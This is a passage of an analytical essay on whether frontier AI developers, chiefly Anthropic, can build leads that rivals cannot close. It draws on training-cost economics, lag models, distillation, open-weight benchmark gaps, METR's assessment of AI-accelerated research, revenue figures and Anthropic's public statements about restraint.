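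Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, push prices down further. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) described a widespread fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and ruin the leaders' margins. But so far the leaders' sales have kept growing. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. These figures show that good models earn a great deal. They are weaker evidence that the best model earns far more than the next best, since several companies shared in the growth.

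### Can the earnings pay for the next model?

Amodei has illustrated the reinvestment loop with round numbers. A company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company also spends $1 billion training the successor, so it loses $800 million. The Decoder quoted him as saying, "Every model is profitable, but the company is unprofitable every year." He gave Patel a larger example that also included the cost of serving customers.

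| | Smaller example | Larger example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the current model | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Revenue from it the next year | $200 million | $4 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | Left out | $1 billion |
| Training the next model | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Company's loss in that year | $800 million | $7 billion |
| Share of the next model that earnings cover | 20% | 30% |

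On these numbers, earnings cover between a fifth and a third of the next model's cost, and investors must supply the rest. In general, if a model earns r times its training cost and the next one costs g times as much to train, earnings cover r/g of the next model's cost. The loop finances itself only if r is at least as large as g. Until then, a company's sales help mainly by attracting more investment.

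Amodei expects training costs to stop growing so fast eventually, because the size of the economy limits what any company can spend. The leaders would then make large profits, but followers would also find it easier to raise money, because the cost of training a frontier model would no longer multiply with each generation. In practice, Anthropic has come much closer to breaking even than in either example, with revenue that nearly covered its operating costs in the first half of 2026.

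Rich incumbents don't need to sell their models to fund training. Google can pay for it out of its advertising business. Meta went further and gave its Llama models away. Korinek and Vipra explained that this lost Meta no important revenue, because it was a latecomer whose profits come from advertising on its social networks. They also pointed to xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months. They took this as a sign of how open the frontier was to anyone "willing to spend the requisite sum".

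That sum keeps rising, however. Suppose that AI companies have a combined $100 billion a year left for training after paying to serve their customers. That is enough for a hundred developers to each train a $1 billion model, for ten to train $10 billion models, or for one to train a $100 billion model. Korinek and Vipra made the same point in general terms, and thought rising costs were part of the reason larger companies took over most of the staff or technology of start-ups such as Inflection AI in 2024. They added that the market is growing too, and that nobody can tell whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

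Amodei also doubts that money is enough to catch up. An investor who puts up $100 billion is betting that the newcomer can do everything the existing companies have learned to do, and if the bet succeeds, the extra competition lowers the profits that attracted the investor. A start-up would struggle to overcome these objections, but Google would not, because its researchers developed the transformer, the design on which all these models depend, and it makes its own chips.

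Followers also benefit because any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute behind leading models has grown 4.1-fold a year, while spending on it has grown 3.09-fold. Assuming better algorithms contribute another factor of three, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, and the cost of each unit falls to roughly a quarter. Matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $250 million after one year and a little over $60 million after two.

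Falling costs let latecomers match older frontier models more cheaply. They don't close the gap with the leader, who benefits from the same lower costs and spends the savings on a larger model. Followers therefore stay in the race but remain behind, and the deck's prediction depends on whether the gap grows.

### A constant lag and a widening one

The lag is the time a follower needs to reach the level that the leader has now. If the leader's effective compute is L, the follower's is F, and the follower's grows by a factor of g each year, then the lag in years is

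log(L/F) / log(g)

If the follower has a tenth of the leader's effective compute and both grow twelvefold a year, the follower lags by log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. Because both grow at the same rate, the leader always has ten times as much and the lag stays the same. The assumed growth rate is realistic, since Korinek put the growth of effective compute at tenfold a year in a talk summarized in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025). At that rate, the lag would be exactly 12 months.

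A constant lag gives little support to the deck's prediction, because the follower could close the gap with a single tenfold increase in spending if it could raise the money.

The gap widens if AI help speeds up only the leader. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a lab with better in-house models makes faster progress on the next version and moves further ahead, as long as new progress does not become harder too quickly. Suppose the help doubles the leader's pace, so that it makes two years' worth of the old progress in one. Its effective compute then grows 12 × 12 = 144-fold a year. After one year the leader is 120 times ahead, and the follower, still growing twelvefold a year, needs log 120 / log 12 = 1.93 years (about 23 months) to reach that level. Each further year of one-sided help adds another 12 months to the follower's delay.

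| Years of one-sided help | Leader's advantage | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level | Months since the leader was at the follower's present level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 times | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 120 times | 23 | 12 |
| 2 | 1,440 times | 35 | 18 |

The last column matters because it shows the lag that people can measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), for instance, counts the days that open-weight models took to match earlier frontier scores. In the example, this backward-looking figure hardly changes in the first year, while the time the follower needs doubles. A steady measured lag is therefore weak evidence that a lead is not widening, at least early in an acceleration.

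One-sided acceleration would also make the gap harder to close with money. If the gap at the start came only from spending, the follower could catch up by matching the leader's budget. A year later, the leader's algorithms would be twelve times better than the follower's, so the follower would have to spend twelve times as much as the leader or find the algorithms itself.

But this result holds only if AI helps the leader and not the follower. If AI doubles the follower's pace as well, the leader stays ten times ahead and the lag falls to log 10 / log 144 years, or less than six months. A general acceleration of AI research would by itself shorten the lag in months.

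There is now evidence that AI speeds up AI research, a claim investors had to take largely on trust in 2023. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, which matches the doubling in the example. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported METR's tentative view that AI help explained about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other labs' models. If the leader alone sped up by a factor of 1.4, the lag in the example would be about 16 months after a year, not 23.

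Mowshowitz (2026) emphasized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. However, METR assessed Anthropic, while the deck's prediction is about how Anthropic compares with everyone else. OpenAI and Google can do research with their own strong models. If the leading company sells its best model to the public, smaller competitors can use that model for research too.

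The leader can respond by using a new model in-house for some months before selling it. Outsiders would then get the model's help later than the leader, and the delay would matter more as the cycle of improvement got shorter. Amodei suggested to Patel that if AI models become able to build AI models, that ability could spread through the whole economy and leave no company with a lasting advantage in anything. He didn't expect this until well after AI had reached the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", so it would do little to help companies that had dropped out by then.

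### The leaked Google memo and the spread of methods

While Anthropic was showing its deck to investors, a Google engineer was telling colleagues nearly the opposite in a memo. Fortune (2023) identified him as Luke Sernau and reported that the memo circulated inside Google in early April. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it. In investors' language, a moat is an advantage that keeps competitors away for a long time.

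Sernau thought that Google and OpenAI were both losing to volunteers. Meta had released its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, and the parameters leaked within about a week. By mid-April people had run LLaMA on a tiny hobby computer and adapted it into chatbots, including Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, and Koala, which cost $100. In more than half of the comparisons in one test, human judges either preferred Koala's answer to ChatGPT's or had no preference.

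A technique called LoRA made much of this possible. A large model stores its parameters in grids of numbers, and ordinary retraining adjusts every number. With LoRA, developers leave a grid unchanged and learn a correction to it, which they build by multiplying two thin strips of numbers. A grid of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million numbers, while two strips of 10,000 by 2 have 40,000 in total, or 2,500 times fewer. Developers can also stack these corrections, so volunteers could build on each other's work for about $100 at a time. Sernau concluded that small models improve faster than giant ones and that Google had "no secret sauce".

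The low prices cover only the last step, though. Meta had paid for LLaMA, and Vicuna learned from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. Sernau called one of the favourable comparisons "suspect" because GPT-4 had judged the answers. He had found that followers can cheaply get near a strong model once somebody else has trained one. In a direct response to the memo, Vipra and Korinek said they saw significant barriers at the frontier and intense competition behind it. Their account fits Sernau's examples better than his own conclusion did, and it does not contradict the deck's claim about the best models.

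Sernau's argument about staff departures was stronger. Google's researchers regularly left for other companies, he wrote, so Google had to assume that its competitors knew whatever it knew. Anthropic itself began with people who had left OpenAI. In 2026, the podcaster Patel similarly told Amodei that few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms.

Companies have responded with secrecy. Google withheld the size and design of its PaLM 2 model, as OpenAI had with GPT-4. Vipra and Korinek thought this made followers less likely to succeed by copying. They also noted that new companies must pay extra to hire people away from the leaders. Amodei claims that Anthropic's staff are unusually hard to poach. When Meta made large offers to AI researchers, he said it was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in a company's mission. He was not a neutral judge,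 and even one researcher who leaves may take the most important ideas with them.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its assessment, explaining that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently the company believes it has secrets that would help its competitors.

### Distillation

A follower can also learn from the leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. It writes or collects a large set of prompts, such as programming problems, and sends them to the stronger model. It keeps the good answers, perhaps after checking that the programs run. Then it trains its own model to produce the same answers. In the textbook form of distillation, the follower's model learns to match the probabilities that the stronger model gives to every possible next token, by minimizing

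−Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the stronger model's probability for token x, q(x) is the weaker model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they train on that, which teaches less per token but still works. The follower saves money because the leader has already paid for finding out what a good answer looks like.

Distillation helps followers by tying their progress to the leader's. Suppose the leader sells a new model two months after finishing it, and a follower needs four months to distil it. If the copy were perfect, the follower would stay six months behind, however fast the leader improved. The lag would not widen as it does in the table, because the follower would speed up whenever the leader did. But real copies usually fall short of the original, and a follower that only imitates can't overtake the leader.

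In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) similarly argued that the lag depends partly on American companies. They divided the capabilities of Chinese models into those produced by China's own chips, researchers and data, and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, returning researchers and other channels. If American companies slowed down, progress in the second group would slow down too. By the same reasoning, a leader that cut off these channels could lengthen the lag without improving its own models.

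Leading companies are trying to stop followers from training on their models' outputs. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) thought they might stop direct attacks fairly easily, for example when one customer sends huge numbers of suspicious requests. It is much harder to stop followers from buying records of other people's conversations with the model. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) saw the restrictions as one reason American models seemed to be moving ahead again, but thought AI's contribution to the leaders' own research might matter more.

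This exposes a conflict within the reconstructed argument. A company has to sell its best model widely to earn far more than its rivals, but competitors can then distil it. Keeping the model back protects it but reduces revenue. A company could try to do both by selling each model only after it has begun using the successor internally. It would give up some revenue and let followers copy the older model, in the hope that its research had moved on by the time they finished. That strategy depends heavily on AI-assisted research being fast, since delaying followers by a few months helps little if models improve slowly.

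### Who "anyone" might be

The reported sentence refers to "companies", in the plural, so "anyone" must mean somebody outside a leading group. If it means only newcomers, the prediction is that no new company will reach the frontier after 2026, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may keep overtaking each other. If it also includes existing rivals, the prediction implies that even Google could not recover if it missed one generation of models.

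High costs, scarce staff and secrecy all make it hard for newcomers to catch up, and both papers by Korinek and Vipra support a prediction that they will struggle. The rise of xAI doesn't refute this, because Musk's company entered the field before the 2025/26 models existed. Existing rivals already have the money, staff and computing power, so to stay ahead of them the leader would need a research advantage that grows faster than they can copy it. The published wording could mean that only newcomers will be unable to catch up, or that existing rivals will be too, and investors who hoped for a single winner could easily have read it the second way.

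In an online discussion of the deck, the pseudonymous writer gwern explained how newcomers might give up even if they could afford to enter. Two companies, say Anthropic and one other, have the best models, and a third considers spending $10 billion to build a better one. The two leaders can respond by cutting prices or releasing an improved model they have been holding back. The newcomer then has only the third-best model, nobody has a reason to buy it, and the company goes bankrupt. Investors foresee this and don't fund the attempt. Gwern compared the situation to Intel and AMD in processors, where challengers had to fear improvements that the incumbents could release at any time.

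Threats to cut prices are often not credible, because the incumbent also loses money by carrying them out. A model held in reserve makes the threat gwern describes more credible, because the leaders have already paid for its training and releasing it costs them little. Suppose a newcomer would earn $40 billion if the leaders didn't respond and nothing if they did. It would risk $10 billion only if it thought the chance of no response was at least one in four.

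Gwern's argument also shows how a company could keep its best model unreleased and still be impossible to catch, which bears on Anthropic's promises of restraint. But the duopoly may be less stable than it looks. Gwern tentatively called it a Bertrand oligopoly, and under Bertrand's assumptions, competition between just two sellers of the same product drives profits to zero. To earn the money for its next model, each leader would need either customers who prefer its current one or a shortage of computing power. It is also unclear why there would be only two leaders. Another participant in the discussion suggested that large customers might keep a second supplier in business to avoid depending on a monopolist, but they might want a third for the same reason.

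The threat of bankruptcy deters only developers that need to make a profit from their models. Meta was willing to give Llama away. A government that doesn't trust foreign companies with its secrets may pay for a national model even if it is only the fifth best in the world, and Chinese developers may have their government's support for reasons other than profit. If such followers can also distil the models the leaders sell, they can stay close without winning many customers.

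## Whether the leaders of 2025 and 2026 can still be caught

The deck's prediction fails if, in a later cycle, a company outside the leading group trains a model that matches or beats the leaders' models. It gains support if the same few companies stay ahead and widen their lead. Nobody can fully test this yet, because in December 2026 the leading companies are still releasing 2026 models. But other companies have had about a year to respond to the best models of 2025.

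Cycles have also become shorter. Anthropic planned to spend 18 months on Claude-Next, but it released three versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026. Companies behind the leaders have had several chances to catch up if each version counts as a cycle, but at most one if a cycle means a new generation built from scratch.

A company can catch up in the models it sells, the models it keeps to itself, or revenue without catching up in the other two. For example, a company that holds back its best model looks weaker than it is, and one with a slightly worse model may still have more customers.

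### Changes at the top

According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's archive of test results, five companies held the frontier at some point between 2023 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The lead changed often in 2025 and 2026, the period the deck singled out. In the second half of 2025, xAI's Grok 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 each topped the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models across many tests. Anthropic moved ahead in 2026, when its Claude Opus 5.5 came first in *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test in which AI agents try to beat human-written programs on computer science research tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came second and third.

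Anthropic's largest published advantage is on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, against about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%, so the record has doubled about four times in just over a year, or roughly once every three months. At that rate, a twofold lead amounts to about three months. The OpenAI score is also for GPT-6 Astra, not the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

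OpenAI's mathematical results from the autumn suggest that it has not fallen hopelessly behind. On 6 October it released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of fast approximate solutions to optimization problems. It also proved that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, as Scott Aaronson explained in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). On 24 November it released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), called the two big open problems in optimization. Between those releases, an Anthropic mathematician found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, as reported in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The companies choose their own problems and publicize their successes, so these proofs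 don't establish which company is ahead.

Amodei has made a stronger claim for Anthropic. In a Bloomberg interview published on 17 June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said, "We're very far ahead right now on model quality." The interviewer, Emily Chang, had pointed out that a developer can switch from Claude to a competitor in an afternoon. She asked whether a long-term lead was possible and how long a serious competitor would need to replicate what Anthropic had built. Amodei didn't say how long it would take. He said Anthropic had never relied on customers being slow to switch, and that what mattered was having a better model and product.

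In context, Amodei was describing a lead that Anthropic has to keep renewing, and he did not repeat the deck's prediction. The remark was also older than it looked, since a photo caption in Egypt Independent dates the interview to 30 April. That was soon after Anthropic had previewed Mythos, a model it was withholding from general release because of its hacking abilities. He may well have been counting Mythos in Anthropic's lead, though customers could not yet compare it with other models.

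### How far behind the open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to track, because outsiders can test them freely and know exactly when they were released. Raschka measured the lags below with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. He included proprietary models only if they were publicly available.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Release of the weights | Lag at release |
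| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

These lags show no clear trend. They also depend on when they are measured, since the lag grows by a day each day until the next open-weight release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. On the same day, Ergo, from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was at the level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier, so money and close ties to a leader had not brought Amazon to the front.

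Raschka's scores also allow a rough estimate of how long Moonshot needs to catch up. Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337, a gap of 31 points. In June, Fable 5 had already reached Ergo's score of 323, so Anthropic's released models gained at most 45 points in the five months to November. At that pace, gaining 31 points would take at least about three and a half months. If Moonshot improves as fast as Anthropic has, it will reach Fable 5.2's level around mid-March 2027, by which time Anthropic will presumably have a better model.

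Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points. The gap could be starting to widen, but the change is small, and lags given in whole months are imprecise.

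The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune their models to questions they know, intentionally or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Barry calculated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking and computer security. Raschka's 93 days may therefore understate how far behind Moonshot is.

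The growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, however, suggests that open models could catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, but that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The lag equals 0.8 of a closed-model doubling, and open models gain about 0.075 of a doubling each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). If both trends continued, open models would catch up in just under eleven months.

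Such extrapolations have a poor record. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin extrapolated the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index to predict when an open model would reach the frontier. On that date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 31 points behind.

Moonshot came close on 23 October, when it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Opus 5.5. Six weeks later, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in the meantime. Part of the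 change could also come from the index itself, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions.

Sources disagree about how much of this closeness Moonshot owes to its own research. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

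Neither side has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves, and both have a stake in the answer. The lags alone can't settle the dispute, because a developer that copies well and one that invents well would look the same on Raschka's chart.

### Research that outsiders can't see

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that a lead could be growing where outsiders can't see it. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, which also covers unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR calculated that scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast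 since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledged that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Raschka and Epoch AI measure the lag of open-weight models against public models, which would explain why they find so little sign of the acceleration.

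METR warned that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The tests cover well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many of them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

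Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted estimates of its algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of its models, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival would need roughly this information to judge how far behind it was. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

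Anthropic's own account was more cautious, at least in public. Its August risk report said that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave an estimate just under two and said the company had plausibly exceeded that factor. METR derived 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

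On 10 November, in an amendment to its registration statement, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such filings, but this claim rests largely on a forecast, and Anthropic made it nine days before its shares began trading, when investors had reason to welcome faster progress.

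The cause of the acceleration affects whether rivals can copy it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected to METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of it. He used a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the useful labour and the compute a company uses to test its ideas stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles this research compute, the pace of progress doubles. Tadepalli argued that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand labour and research compute together, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. A rich competitor can buy research compute, so if he is right, money could close more of the gap than METR's figure implies.

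Competitors also have people researching AI and AI systems that help with the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites OpenAI's report from July that the share of its research compute spent running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. For Anthropic, it cites a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. These figures measure different things, and neither translates directly into a pace of progress, but they make it unlikely that only Anthropic is accelerating.

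METR's pooled estimate for all developers, 1.4, could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the rest. METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Nobody has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google, so the gap between the leaders' unreleased models is largely unknown.

### Revenue and computing power

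Revenue has shifted more than model quality. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $100 million in September 2023. Amodei told Bloomberg in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a faster pace than the tenfold annual growth the company had planned for. Todd put OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August.

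OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). That figure isn't quite comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI had used the same method, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). By that method, OpenAI's revenue in September was about level with Anthropic's in August. The difference in growth rates is better evidence of a change than either total.

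This history counts against the idea that an early lead in sales lasts, since Anthropic came from far behind and overtook the company that had made chatbots popular. Supporters of the deck's prediction could reply that Anthropic has since become the kind of leader the deck described, and that the money will now keep it ahead.

It could also help in a way that doesn't depend on spending. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested that closed developers could pull ahead by continuously training their models on user feedback. A company with more customers would get more feedback, so its model would improve in ways that a follower with few customers could not easily imitate.

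Closed labs have more resources, but their lead over open models has not visibly grown so far. Lambert found this surprising given the differences in compute, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his predictions, though he also thought that closed models were more robust than open ones with similar scores. On Interconnects, he has described open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A constant lead of a few months can be very profitable if customers will pay for those tasks before cheaper models can do them.

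Followers can still raise money. The Information reported that DeepSeek relied entirely on its chief executive's own wealth until Mythos alarmed him, and then raised $7.4 billion from outside investors. That was the largest first funding round by a Chinese start-up, but less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Amodei told Bloomberg that the market for computing power was "liquid" and that a company with enough demand could get what it needed within a month or two. That would apply to Google and OpenAI as much as to Anthropic. DeepSeek is in a worse position because American export controls limit which chips it can buy.

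### Which readings of the prediction survive

If the prediction meant that whoever led in 2025 would stay ahead of every rival, it has failed. Three companies took the lead in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic overtook all of them in 2026. An investor who backed Anthropic on this reading would have done very well, but because Anthropic came from behind, which this reading ruled out.

The deck's prediction has also failed for released models, if it meant that outsiders would soon be far behind the frontier. In October 2026, Moonshot ranked second on a major index at half the leader's price. This counts against the prediction even if distillation explains most of it, because the deck made no exception for followers who copy.

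A narrower reading has held so far, since no company from outside the leading group has taken the lead since the 2025 models appeared. DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba have all come close at times, but they are not among the five companies that *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* lists as having held the lead. A year is a short test, though, because xAI took 17 months from its founding to produce a top-three model, and a company founded when GPT-5 came out has not yet had that long.

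It is too early to judge whether the gap will grow until nobody can close it. The released models show little sign of this, and the evidence that might show it is mostly inside Anthropic or in the redacted parts of METR's assessment. Based on public evidence, OpenAI or Google could easily take a clear lead in 2027, but an open-weight developer is unlikely to. The deck's prediction would look much stronger if both OpenAI and Google failed to match Anthropic through two new generations of models, or if the open-weight lag on private tests passed a year and kept rising. A study of OpenAI and Google with the access that METR had at Anthropic could answer the question sooner by showing whether AI is speeding up all three companies or mainly one.

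## Anthropic's public statements about restraint, set against the deck

A year before the deck became news, Dario Amodei said publicly that Anthropic should not race ahead of other developers. The deck's prediction that the leading companies would soon be impossible to catch seems to conflict with that. A developer can show restraint in four ways, so whether the two conflict depends on what Anthropic had said it would hold back.

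| Kind of restraint | What the company avoids | What it may still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Training models beyond the frontier | Sell and advertise the models it has |
| Release | Giving customers or the public models beyond the frontier | Train such models for its own research |
| Publication | Publishing methods that would speed up other developers | Use those methods in its own products |
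| Promotion | Stirring up excitement about giant models | Train and sell them quietly |

A company can't release a model it hasn't trained, so restraint in training covers release as well. Apart from that, a company can keep any of the four and drop the rest. In 2026, for example, Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026). But it had already trained and announced the model, so it held back only the release.

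In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and customers kept access to all the current models. He called the delay "very substantial" and asked Congress for rules on AI, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is a weaker form of restraint than a refusal, since Anthropic still intends to train the model.

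In September 2026, Amodei had just urged the whole industry to release new capabilities more slowly, but three unnamed sources said Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

### Early statements

From the start, Anthropic presented itself as a company that would deploy AI systems as well as research them. Its launch statement of May 2021, quoted in the researcher Andy Matuschak's public notes, *Anthropic AI*, said it planned to build more capable and reliable AI systems and "then deploy these systems". VentureBeat recalled that Amodei already saw many opportunities to create commercial value, but he apparently had no plan for doing so. He later told Fortune that the founders had no idea how they would make money, "or when, or under what conditions".

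The fullest early statement about restraint is in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast interview published on 4 March 2022 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. The host asked how Anthropic fitted into a race towards ever larger models. Dario Amodei said Anthropic had to build large models to study their safety, but should not race ahead, make its models "way bigger" than those of other organizations, or "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models or the latest advances". He said it would do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

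These remarks cover training and promotion. The standard for training is loose, since a model slightly bigger than any other would meet it. Daniela Amodei said Anthropic published its safety research so that others could use it. She and her brother Dario left open whether Anthropic would release its models. She said the company's work could later include "deployments of various different types", and Dario said deploying a product was something "we may choose to do".

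They also explained why Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may put a stated public purpose ahead of shareholders' returns. Daniela Amodei gave an example similar to a choice the company faced within months. If Anthropic considered a language model unsafe, it could do more safety research before releasing it and would be well protected if shareholders sued over the lost profit.

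### The decision to hold Claude back

By the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 staff and a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen before, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in Time. *Anthropic*, Singh's 2026 profile in Open Magazine, describes employees debating on Slack whether to release the chatbot, Claude. Some worried that if it succeeded, other labs would rush to release their own chatbots with less testing. Amodei decided to keep Claude inside the company for more safety tests. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT.

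Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision to hold back was right, though it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do well by cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Two labs would both have more time for testing if neither released a chatbot, but each could win customers and investors by going first. Anthropic held back and OpenAI released one, so Anthropic lost the chance to lead the market and the race began anyway.

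In February 2026 Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" on a podcast, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). NDTV's report on the same interview said he had feared pushing other companies to launch models without proper safety checks. According to Singh, the founders have told investors in the stock market listing that they would be prepared to make the same choice again.

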